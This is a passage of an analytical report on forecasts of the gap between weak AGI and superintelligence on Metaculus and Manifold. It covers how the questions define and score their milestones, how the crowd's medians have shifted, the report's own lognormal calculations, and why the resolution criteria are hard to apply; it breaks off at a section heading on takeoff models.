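# Forecasts of the time from weak AGI to superintelligence on Metaculus and similar platforms

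## What the questions ask and how they define their terms

Metaculus is a forecasting website where people give probabilities for future events and earn scores once the outcome is known. One of its questions asks how many months will pass between the first "weakly general" artificial intelligence and the first superintelligent one. In mid-2026 the median answer from 357 forecasters was 28.1 months. The 25th percentile was 8.45 months, and the 75th was 117 months, or nearly ten years.

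Interest in the figure comes from an older debate about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff of a few weeks would leave people almost no time to notice and correct a problem, while one of ten years would leave time for laws, research and second attempts. The Metaculus figure is relevant to that debate, but it measures the time between two milestones whose definitions differ from what most people would guess from their names.

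The user casens (2021) posed the question just described, number 9062, under the title *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, and this report calls number 9062 the gap question. It measures time from when a system meets the tests in question 3479, which is about the date of the first weakly general AI. Question 4123, the oracle question, has the same starting point but a different endpoint. Question 5121 is about general AI, a more demanding milestone that falls between the start and end of the gap question.

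### From individual forecasts to a community prediction

Forecasters on the gap question use sliders to draw a probability curve over the possible lengths of the gap. They can combine up to five separate humps, so a forecaster can show that they expect either a very fast takeoff or a very slow one, with little chance of anything in between.

Metaculus then combines the curves into one distribution, the community prediction. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. The median of the combined distribution is 28.1 months. Its wide middle half reflects both the uncertainty within each person's forecast and the disagreement between people, and the published quartiles don't show how much comes from each.

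Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight than old ones. Its rule of thumb is that about √N people must forecast or update to substantially shift a question with N forecasters, which means 19 people for the gap question. If all 357 forecasts still stand, the newest 100 carry about 95% of the weight and the older half carries less than 1%, so the median at any moment depends mostly on far fewer than 357 people. Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. The gap question runs from 2021 to 2150, so under the default setting forecasts last almost 13 years and none will lapse before 2034.

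For a numerical question, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the score as the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster placed on the true answer. This rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Metaculus presents the result as a Baseline score, which compares the forecast with a flat curve over the whole range, and a Peer score, which compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question.

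Both scores are averages over time, from the day a question opens to the day it is due to close. When a question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. This is a sensible guard against gaming, but it can leave even good forecasters with low scores on a question that closes in 2150. If the gap question resolved at the start of 2030, only eight of its 128 years would count, and a forecaster whose curve had merited 100 points throughout would finish with about six. The reward for careful work on this question is small and probably distant, and forecasters stake no money on it. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, they compete for leaderboard places, medals and tournament prizes, and many take part because they enjoy it or want to be right.

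Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, which means ruling on what happened. They can enter a value or rule that the answer fell outside the question's range. They can also declare the question Ambiguous, if the facts remain too uncertain, or Annulled, if the facts are clear but the wording did not cover them or one of the question's assumptions failed. Metaculus gives no scores for Ambiguous or Annulled questions.

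### The start: weak AGI

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, set the starting line on 18 January 2020. A single system has to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, which means holding a text conversation that judges cannot tell from a human's (the Loebner Prize was a yearly contest for chatbots);
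- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the exam pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

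Anthony described these as tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. They are samples of ability rather than jobs, and were chosen in early 2020, when separate programs mostly handled language, mathematics and game-playing.

That separation explains the most important condition, that the system must be "unified". In the wording Matuschak reproduces in his notes on AI timelines, the system should be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress aloud while playing a video game. This rules out four specialist programs bundled behind a common front end. Anthony added that it is not meant as a further test of introspection. The question's title also requires a public announcement, so a system that a laboratory keeps to itself does not qualify.

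### The finish: superintelligent AI, or an oracle

The gap question's end point is much more demanding than its starting point. casens defined a superintelligent AI as one that can perform any task humans could perform in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in that field. The examples include making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, creating original art, designing software and AI professionally, providing psychotherapy, cooking and serving food, and playing physical sports at the top level.

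Two clauses make this requirement easier to meet. The AI may design sub-agents, so it could use one robot to beat professional footballers and another to operate on brains, even if neither robot could do both. For any given task, the AI must either already have the ability or be able to learn or invent it in less than seven days, with access to the internet, computing power and resources like those of other AIs of its time. This limit applies to each task separately. It looks generous for purely mental skills but could be very strict for physical ones, because the AI might have to produce a working robot footballer within a week.

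The question compares AI with humans as they were in 2021, so the standard does not rise if later AI makes people more capable. To count as superintelligent, an AI only has to match the best human in each field. Many writers reserve "superintelligence" for something that far outstrips every human, so by their definition this endpoint would come too early.

Barnett's May 2020 question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, uses a different end point, the first superintelligent oracle. An oracle, in the sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made familiar, is a system that only answers questions. An AI that could tell a surgeon how to perform any operation, better than any colleague could, might serve as an oracle in medicine even if no robot could perform the surgery.

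If the oracle is the easier target, one would expect it to come sooner. In October 2025, casens's page showed a lower median for the oracle question (22.4 months) than for the gap question (32.6 months), as expected, but a higher upper quartile (about 159 months, against 135). However, different people answer the two questions, and those who forecast on the oracle may take "superintelligent" to mean a higher standard.

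### General AI, the milestone in between

Question 5121 also requires a unified system, but its four tests are harder, and only some humans need to be able to pass them. In the version that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* recorded in March 2026, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges actively try to identify it as a machine. It must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or an equivalent, from written instructions. It must average at least 90% on a broad question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues; an earlier wording, which the forecasting site Mantic reproduces, also required at least 75% in every subject. Finally, it must solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, with one attempt at each. The model car is the biggest change from the weak AGI question because it requires the system to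 act in the physical world. A system could pass all four tests and still be far less capable than the best human in most occupations.

### Answer scales and dates

The gap question accepts answers from 0.033 months (one day) to 600 months (50 years). The oracle question has the same lower limit and an upper limit of 360 months (30 years). Both ranges are open, so forecasters can put probability beyond either end without saying where. If the answer falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the forecast like a yes-or-no question, using the total probability the forecaster put on that side.

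Forecasters put a fair amount of probability on very short and very long gaps. In July 2025 Metaculus showed 1.2% for a gap shorter than a day and 12.1% for one longer than 50 years. On the oracle question, when 233 people had forecast, it showed 3.1% below a day and 14.6% above 30 years. These long tails are a good reason to quote the median rather than the mean. The 12.1% above 50 years (600 months) alone adds more than 72 months to the mean, and how much more depends on lengths that nobody has stated. Ratios also describe the crowd's uncertainty better than differences do. In the mid-2026 forecast, the median is a little over three times the lower quartile, and the upper quartile is about four times the median.

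The gap question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2200 and the oracle question on 1 January 2300. Metaculus treats such dates as rough guides for its administrators, not as predictions. The administrators can resolve a question as soon as events meet its criteria.

### What the definitions imply for the length of the gap

The Metaculus gap runs from when an AI passes four tests to when AI can do all human work. A system could pass the tests and still be unable to run a long project unsupervised, wire a house or look after a patient, so most people would not consider it human-level. The gap includes all the time developers need to fix those shortfalls, and then to get from ordinary competence to the level of the best humans. It would be shorter, perhaps much shorter, if it started at full human-level AI instead. So someone could expect a very fast takeoff in the usual sense and still forecast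 several years on Metaculus.

The length of the gap could also depend mainly on physical work. If software outperforms every scientist and programmer while robots lag, the gap continues until robots catch up or the AI can produce suitable ones within a week. Forecasters who expect software to improve quickly and robots slowly have reason to give a long answer, and you can't tell from the median how many forecasters expect this.

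Forecasts on the general AI question (5121) are a partial check on the crowd's reasoning. A system that can do every human task should also be able to pass that question's tests, so superintelligent AI should not arrive before general AI. Some years ago, the forecasts implied that it would. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* pointed out that the crowd expected general AI eleven years after weak AGI but superintelligence only about ten months after weak AGI.

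The mid-2026 forecasts are more consistent with each other. Metaculus gave median dates of September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for general AI. Adding the median gap of 28.1 months to the first date puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI, which should come first. But medians add up exactly only in special cases, such as when a longer wait for weak AGI always goes with a longer gap. If the wait and the gap are independent, their long upper tails push the combined median later, and a rough calculation from the published quartiles gives superintelligence somewhat less than even odds of arriving by November 2030. The forecasts then don't contradict each other outright, but they leave very little time between general AI, which must be able to build a model car, and superintelligence, which must be able to do everything.

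## What the crowd has forecast since 2020

Metaculus opened the oracle question in May 2020 and the gap question on 30 December 2021, so the gap question's record effectively starts in 2022. Its early values survive mostly in writing about other subjects. In August 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander cited the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* to explain why he couldn't take predictions about 2050 seriously. According to the passage preserved on the wiki page *Superintelligence*, the Metaculus forecast was then for AGI in 2029 and superintelligence 41 months later.

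Other early quotations are much lower. The thread under *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* gives ten months, which could come from either question. That figure probably dates from 2022 or early 2023, since the crowd still expected general AI in 2038. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, probably written around the start of 2024, gives 25.8 months. Within about two years, people quoted crowd forecasts of 10, 26 and 41 months.

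### The gap question from late 2024

The record is better from November 2024 onwards:

| Date | Median gap in months (middle half) | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 (12.1 to 141.6) | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 (8.2 to 120) | 320 |
| Late October 2025 | 32.8 (9.5 to 135) | 332 |
| March 2026 | 34.5 (9.4 to 124) | 339 |
| Autumn 2026 | 28.1 (8.5 to 117) | 357 |

The last row is the 28.1-month forecast discussed above, which dates from autumn 2026 rather than the middle of the year. Metaculus showed it next to a general AI median of November 2030, but that median was still February 2033 on 20 June, and a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog quoted February 2033 on 4 September.

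The median has fallen by a third in two years. Nearly all of the fall came before July 2025, and since then the median has risen to 34.5 months and fallen back. These movements are small for such a wide forecast, as every median in the table lies well inside every middle half. They may also reflect the forecasts of very few people. By Metaculus' rule of thumb, 17 to 19 forecasters are enough to shift this question substantially, and 37 joined between November 2024 and July 2025. The drop from 42 to 30 months could therefore have come from new forecasters, with hardly anyone changing their mind.

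The median gap forecast on Metaculus fell by a year between November 2024 and July 2025, but not all of the distribution shifted towards shorter gaps. The probability of a gap of less than a day fell from 2.1% to 1.2%, while the probability of a gap of more than 50 years rose from 10.7% to 12.1%.

The width of the forecast has barely changed. The upper quartile was about 12 times the lower one in November 2024, and between 13 and 15 times in every later row. So far, forecasters have not become surer about what follows weak AGI, even as weak AGI itself gets closer.

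### The oracle question moved the other way

In December 2024, the median forecast for Metaculus's oracle question was 19.7 months, with an interquartile range of 4.5 to 119 months, based on 231 forecasters. The median was 19.1 months in early 2025, 22.4 in October 2025 and 28.8 in March 2026. Over this period, it rose from less than half of the gap question's median to more than four-fifths of it.

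This may mean forecasters came to think that physical skills would add little time once a machine could answer any question better than a human expert, but the group is too small to support that conclusion firmly. Only nine people joined the oracle question between December 2024 and October 2025, yet its upper quartile rose from 119 to 159 (Metaculus's October figure) over the same months. About 15 forecasters can move this question substantially, and nobody outside Metaculus can see how many of them also answered the gap question.

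### The start date has moved more than the gap

Forecasts of when weak AGI will arrive have been much less steady. In 2023 The Decoder reported that the median had moved nearly 17 years closer in about a year, from October 2042 to January 2026.

The forecasts have moved less since then. The median date on Anthony's question was October 2027 in November 2024 and again a year later. It moved to June 2028 by June 2026, then back to September 2027 that autumn. The forecast for general AI moved further, from February 2033 to November 2030 in less than two months. From March to the autumn of 2026, the median gap shortened by only about six months.

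The autumn forecast for weak AGI has a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, and the snapshot was online on 26 October. If it was current on that day, the crowd was placing a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. Some of that probability may come from old forecasts that nobody has updated, and some from people who think a system has already passed the tests and that Metaculus will eventually rule that it has.

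People have tried to explain the earlier swings without much success. A comment on Chris Leong's March 2023 post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, included a plot of the general AI forecast, which moved later through 2021 and then sharply earlier. Another commenter said a run of impressive models in the spring of 2022 would have been an obvious cause, except that the turn seemed to come in December 2021. Someone replied that the data were too noisy to pin the turn to a month, and suggested that forecasters had noticed early results from models that write out their reasoning step by step.

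The same thread shows the risk of extrapolating a crowd's revisions. A straight line through the whole series implied that general AI would arrive on 9 October 2025, and a line through the forecasts from 2022 onwards implied 31 October 2023. Both dates have passed and the question is still open. The fall in the median forecast for the gap, from 42 to 28 months, is no more reliable as a trend.

### The chances of a very short or very long gap

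Metaculus gives three points on its latest curve, at 8.45, 28.1 and 117 months. The probabilities that follow are this report's own, calculated from a lognormal curve fitted to those points. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suits a forecast whose uncertainty is better expressed as a multiple than as a fixed number of months.

The median puts the centre of the bell curve at ln 28.1, or 3.34. Quartiles of a bell curve lie 0.674 standard deviations either side of the centre, so the standard deviation is

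σ = (ln 117 − ln 8.45) / (2 × 0.674) ≈ 1.95

and the chance of a gap shorter than t months is Φ((ln t − 3.34) / 1.95), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives:

| Length of the gap | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under one month | 4% |
| Under six months | 21% |
| Under one year | 33% |
| Over ten years | 23% |

The chance of a gap longer than ten years should be just under 25%, because the published upper quartile is 117 months, so the fitted curve slightly underestimates the chance of long gaps. It also underestimates the chance of extreme gaps, both short and long. The same method applied to the July 2025 quartiles gives a 0.03% chance of a gap under a day and a 7% chance of one over 50 years, while the crowd's actual figures were 1.2% and 12.1%. The actual community prediction for a gap under a month is probably somewhat above 4%.

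The crowd gives roughly a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of weak AGI and nearly a one-in-four chance that it takes more than a decade, so it is far from a consensus on two or three years. Quoting only the median omits both possibilities, which call for very different preparations.

The fitted curve also implies a mean gap of around 187 months, or more than 15 years. This is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), the formula for the mean of a lognormal distribution, and that factor is about 6.7 here. The same curve gives only about one chance in six that the gap will last that long. The mean is so much higher than the median because a gap can be at most 28 months shorter than the median but hundreds of months longer.

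### Adding the gap to the date of weak AGI

Adding the median gap to the median date of weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the general AI median. But adding medians in effect assumes that a later weak AGI always comes with a longer gap. If the date and the gap are independent, the combined median falls later.

This calculation is also the report's own. It uses a lognormal curve for the time until weak AGI, measured from the start of January 2026, which passes through all three published quartiles (September 2026, September 2027 and November 2029). The curve's 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles serve as five equally likely arrival dates. For each date, the fitted gap curve gives the chance that superintelligence follows before the end of 2031.

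| Weak AGI arrives (20% each) | Months left until the end of 2031 | Chance that the gap is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 68 | 67% |
| November 2026 | 61 | 66% |
| September 2027 | 52 | 62% |
| March 2029 | 34 | 54% |
| February 2034 | none | 0% |

The average of the last column is 50%, so the combined median falls at about the end of 2031, nearly two years later than simple addition gives. The May 2026 date has already passed, but replacing it with late October 2026 lowers the average by less than one percentage point. The combined median is later because a very late weak AGI rules out superintelligence by the end of 2031 however short the gap, while a very early one still leaves a one-in-three chance of missing that date.

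If the quantities are independent, superintelligence has about a 45% chance of arriving by 8 November 2030. That is the median date for general AI, which therefore has a 50% chance of arriving by then. These forecasts are only just consistent, because they imply that superintelligence exists in about nine out of ten futures where general AI exists by that day. For the October 2025 forecasts, the same calculation gives superintelligence about a 51% chance of arriving by the general AI median of June 2033, slightly more than the 50% for general AI itself.

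Independence is also a generous assumption, because anyone who thinks AI research is harder than it looks has reason to expect both a late weak AGI and a long gap. That correlation pulls the combined median back towards January 2030, and if it is strong enough, the forecasts contradict each other again.

Forecasters have argued for years about whether these forecasts are consistent. When *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* appeared, the median dates for weak and general AI were 57 months apart, but the median gap between weak AI and superintelligence was under 26 months. One commenter replied that even perfectly consistent forecasters can produce medians that don't subtract correctly. In the thread under Leong's post, someone else had insisted that the criteria still require the gap to be at least as long as the wait between weak and general AI. Both are right, because the rule holds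 in every individual future but need not hold between medians. This property of medians can explain the ten-month shortfall in the autumn 2026 forecasts, but hardly the older forecasts, which put general AI 11 years after weak AI and superintelligence only ten months after it.

Other commenters had simpler explanations: different people answer the different questions, and it is easy to forget to update an old forecast. The numbers of participants fit the first explanation. Around 1,800 people have forecast the date of weak AGI and 1,900 the date of general AI, about five times as many as have forecast the gap.

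### Manifold's markets on a fast takeoff

Manifold is a prediction market where people trade mostly with play money, and the price of an answer serves as its probability. Its users have created at least two markets about the same interval, neither of which uses Metaculus' definitions.

Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* requires a superintelligent system to emerge and cause significant disruption within six months of the first AGI. One or two events such as mass layoffs, a major advance in medicine or the solution of a long-standing problem in mathematics are enough. AGI counts as achieved when experts generally agree that it has been, so the six months probably start later than they would under Metaculus' four tests.

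In February 2026, the market's roughly 20 traders put the probability of a fast takeoff at 8% before 2027 and 20% before 2030. "After 2030 / Never" stood at 84%, so it and "before 2030" added up to 104% instead of 100%. The price for "before 2025" was also slightly above the price for "before 2026", even though anything that happens before 2025 also happens before 2026. Errors of a few points are unsurprising with so few traders, and they make the prices too unreliable for fine comparisons.

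The 20% on Manifold is the probability that AGI arrives before 2030 and is followed by a fast and disruptive takeoff, while the 21% from the fitted Metaculus curve is the probability of a gap under six months. A Manifold trader who was certain that takeoff would be fast, but expected AGI in 2035, would have bought "After 2030 / Never", and so would someone who expected a takeoff lasting 20 years. The price is therefore weak evidence of how long the gap would be if AGI did arrive.

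Another Manifold market relies on monthly polls of the site's users instead of expert judgment. One poll asks whether weak AGI exists, and a companion poll, planned to start in September 2024, asks the same about weak superintelligence. The polls don't define either term, except to say that a "weak" system need not act in the physical world. The market resolves to yes if the superintelligence poll gets more yes than no answers within six months of the AGI poll first doing so, or before the AGI poll does.

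When the market opened, a third of poll respondents already thought weak AGI existed, and the market's creator projected that a majority would think so by February 2025. The creator saw the polls as more scientific than criteria "chosen by a single person". The polls make the market easy to settle, because anyone can count votes. But they measure the time Manifold's users take to change their minds about two undefined words, and that time could be short or long regardless of how AI develops.

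## Why the questions are hard to resolve

Metaculus can't score the gap question until it rules on when weak AGI arrived and when superintelligence did. It has made neither ruling, and people already disagree about the first.

### Which of the four tests have AI systems passed?

On 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, counted three of the four weak AGI tests as passed, with only the Atari game left. Blockchain News, which reported the count, said OpenAI's GPT-3 had passed the Winograd test and its GPT-4 had passed the SAT. The count is a fair judgment of what AI can do, but all three passes look doubtful under the question's wording.

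GPT-3 is an odd choice for the Winograd test. OpenAI reported in 2020 that it scored just under 90% on the original sentences, but only about 78% on Winogrande, a larger and harder set of the kind the question describes. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on Winogrande in 2023. A leading model of 2026 would very likely reach 90%, but resolving the question would require a score from the same system that passes the other tests.

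OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored at the 89th percentile on SAT mathematics, well above the required 75th. But the question also limits the training data to ten SAT exams. AI companies train their models on much of the public web, which contains far more than ten, and they don't publish a full list of what they used. Read literally, this limit may exclude every leading model.

The Turing test is the least settled of the three. The Loebner Prize ended after 2019, and nobody won the silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, an essay written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, reconstructs the format from the 2018 contest. In each 25-minute round, each of four judges questioned one bot and one human, and a bot had to fool half of the judges to win silver. The essay rates this as the hardest of the four tests because judges can look for a weak point and keep testing it. A bot can also give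 itself away by giving facts few people know, such as the exact population of Norway.

The best-known evidence of a pass comes from much shorter conversations. In a study that traders discussed under Manifold's *AGI When?*, participants chatted for five minutes and took GPT-4.5, prompted to act human, for the real person 73% of the time. At that rate, it would fool at least two of four independent Loebner judges about 94% of the time, but nobody knows how far the rate would fall over 25 minutes with expert judges. The format is also noisy. A bot that judges couldn't tell from a human would fool each one with probability one half, so it would fool fewer than two judges and miss silver in 5 contests out of 16. That makes it hard to say what "reliably" passing would mean.

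Metaculus has had trouble resolving questions about this test before. It resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) as Ambiguous. As of December 2024, a more popular question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had closed with 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60% but had not yet been resolved.

Even if Metaculus accepted all three passes, they would not resolve the weak AGI question, because they came from three different models and the question requires one system to meet all the criteria. Newer models can probably do what older ones did, but someone would still have to demonstrate this with a single system.

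### The Montezuma's Revenge run

In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug posted a run in which GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released, played *Montezuma's Revenge* through level 3, pausing to reason as it went. Krug doubted that the run met the fine print. Here is how it compares with each clause:

| Clause | Does the run meet it? |
|---|---|
| Explore all 24 rooms | Unclear. A player can finish a level without entering every room, so a ruling would need a log of the rooms visited. |
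| Less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Probably, if the clock stops while the game is paused. |
| Screen images and standard controls only | Depends on whether the software around the model gave it anything else, such as data from the game's memory or the chance to reload a saved position. |
| Learn the game | Arguable. Astra had probably read guides to this famous game during training. |
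| One unified system | Only if the same model also passes the other three tests. |

The pauses may matter least, though they look like the biggest departure from ordinary play. When Anthony wrote the question, game-playing programs learned by trial and error over enormous amounts of play. A limit of 100 hours, or 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, ruled most of them out. The clause therefore seems to be about how much experience a system needs, and thinking during a pause adds no experience. But the game partly tests timing, and a human player can't stop the action before every jump. The missing room count is a more serious problem, but easier to fix.

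The software around a model can make a large difference to its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. With the second set-up, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. A model that does this well on new games can very likely explore 24 rooms of an old one, so the remaining difficulty is mostly in running the test properly and deciding what counts.

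Metaculus still listed the weak AGI question as open in late October 2026, and no ruling on Krug's run has come to light.

### What a ruling would do to the forecast

If Metaculus decided that weak AGI arrived in September 2026, adding the median gap of 28.1 months would put superintelligence in January 2029, with a middle half from about May 2027 to June 2036. If it chose March 2027 instead, all these dates would be six months later.

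This arithmetic is easy to misuse, because a ruling about an old video game has no effect on when superintelligence arrives. Someone who expects superintelligence in January 2030 should forecast a gap of 28 months if weak AGI arrives in September 2027, and 40 months if Metaculus decides it arrived a year earlier. So if Metaculus sets an earlier date for weak AGI, forecasters should at least partly lengthen the gap, rather than move their date for superintelligence earlier by the same amount.

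A late test has the opposite effect. If nobody runs a proper Turing test until September 2028, the same forecaster's gap shrinks to 16 months, although AI has developed exactly as before. The distortion grows when progress is fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is now making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a test that comes a year late misses two years of progress at the old pace. In the extreme case, superintelligence arrives before anyone has finished testing for weak AGI, and the measured gap is zero or negative.

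Metaculus might avoid this by backdating the start to when a capable system first existed. The gap question's title leaves some room for that, since it refers to when a weak AGI is "created". But the weak AGI question's title also requires testing and a public announcement, which points to the later date.

### Who would verify superintelligence?

The arrival of superintelligence will be harder to judge than that of weak AGI. No one can test an AI on every task that people could do in 2021, so a sceptic can always name one that hasn't been tested. One failed attempt doesn't show that the AI falls short either, because it has a week to learn each task.

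Mathematics is the easiest case to resolve. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. An internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. Even so, Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that formal validation could take several years. Nobel committees often wait decades to recognise work. Psychotherapy, cooking and original art have no equivalent of a proof checker, and a trial of an AI therapist against the best human ones would be slow and open to dispute. Sport is easier to score, but someone has to build the robots and arrange the matches, and by then the best athletes of 2021 will be past their peak.

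Metaculus' administrators would presumably wait for overwhelming evidence before ruling that superintelligence had arrived, which would lengthen the measured gap. A late ruling on weak AGI would shorten it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Declaring AGI without a test

Company leaders have been much quicker to announce AGI. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought the company had reached AGI, but left readers to decide. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived (Roytburg, 2026). The Next Web (2026) noted that Huang had sold the chips used to train Astra and was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. OpenAI's official account didn't use the term AGI.

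*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reported that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, test or threshold. It compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed and found none that was generally accepted. For tests of conversation, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with what other systems had done, since a more capable internal model had produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof.

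Declarations like these are a poor way to set the start date. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reported that Huang had already said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved. His statements therefore give two start dates more than five months apart, a difference of a fifth of the median gap. The four tests are awkward, but they give people something specific to check.

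### Do four narrow tests show generality?

Critics of the weak AGI question object that a pronoun puzzle, a school mathematics exam, a chat and a video game test only a small part of human ability, so a system could pass all four and still be useless at most jobs. Defenders usually reply that a single unified system has to pass them all.

A developer could still take one large language model and train it further on exactly these four tasks. The same network would handle all of them and could talk about its reasoning, so it would seem to satisfy the unity clause without being better at anything else. In practice this worry has faded, because general-purpose models now do well on a huge range of tasks that nobody specifically trained them on. But those other tasks are what show that the models are general, and the four tests add little to that evidence.

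The tests can also exclude capable systems. A system that could do most office work would still not count as weak AGI if no one had put it through a Loebner-style contest. The critics seem right that the tests don't define general intelligence. This matters less than it sounds for timing the gap to superintelligence, which requires a clear starting point more than one that defines general intelligence. The bigger problem is that the starting point has also turned out to be unclear.

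### Would a resolution council help?

One remedy is a resolution council, which Metaculus already uses for some questions that depend on judgment. Metaculus picks one or more people who know the subject, and they decide how the question resolves. The general AI question has a similar rule for disputes, under which the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote.

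A council could make the weak AGI question much easier to resolve with perhaps only weeks of work. It could rule in advance on whether pausing is allowed, replace the defunct Loebner contest with a specified one, and decide how to handle the SAT training data. Then it could ask someone to run the tests on a single current model.

The choice of council members would be contentious. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on agreement among industry experts, and one trader refused to bet on those terms, saying such experts are biased. The September declarations partly support that objection, so a council would need members with no stake in an AI company. It would also have to be careful about changing the rules after people have forecast. Someone who took the SAT clause literally and predicted a late date could fairly complain if a council waived it. Alexander (2026),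 in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus trip people up by gaming resolution criteria, and a badly run council would make that worse.

A council would help less in deciding whether an AI is superintelligent. It could make a ruling possible by replacing "any task" with a list of, say, 50 demanding ones, but the question would then measure the time to a different and probably easier milestone.

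### How much weight can the forecasts bear?

The gap forecast comes from a few hundred people who chose to answer, and who may never receive a meaningful score for it. Some tournaments have tried to avoid the long wait for a score. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 scored its long-run questions with "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This method gives scores quickly, but it can reward agreement as well as insight. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* cautions that there is limited evidence that superforecasters, people with exceptional records on ordinary questions, are also unusually accurate on technical subjects like AI or over long periods.

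Forecasters on the gap question also have to imagine a world in which weak AGI has officially arrived and predict what happens next. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this success will carry over to several other kinds, including conditional ones. It is also unclear how well the human crowd's success on traditional questions carries over to conditional ones.

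People's record on AI questions that have been settled is mixed, and their recent errors have mostly been in one direction. Todd, who is a forecaster as well as a commentator, compared predictions with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
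| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 (Navier–Stokes, not yet formally validated) |

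Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had given the mathematics milestone a 7% chance of being reached by the end of 2027. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Other evidence is more favourable to forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as growth in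 computing power. Earlier studies found that Metaculus' AI forecasts were better than chance but worse than the site's average.

If AI advances one and a half times as fast as forecasters assume at every stage, a gap of 28 months becomes 19. But faster progress than expected on benchmarks doesn't show that every stage will be faster. Benchmarks mostly measure work done on a computer, and the criteria for superintelligence include surgery, cooking and football, so forecasters who underestimate progress in mathematics may not be underestimating progress in robotics.

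Forecasts of weak AGI have been too early, even though AI has exceeded most forecasts of its abilities. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* reports that the crowd once gave a 25% chance of weak AGI by July 2024, and the 2023 median of January 2026 also proved too early. The most likely explanation is that forecasters paid more attention to the technology than to whether anyone would run a discontinued chatbot contest. Forecasts of the time from weak AGI to superintelligence depend on the same overlooked details.

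## How the crowd compares with takeoff models and expert panels

Forecasters on Metaculus don't have to explain how they reached 28 months. Some researchers instead build takeoff models, which use equations to calculate the length of takeoff from assumptions about computing power, research labour and diminishing returns. These models can be as wrong as the crowd, but people who disagree with one can see which assumption they would change.

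### How a takeoff model produces a duration

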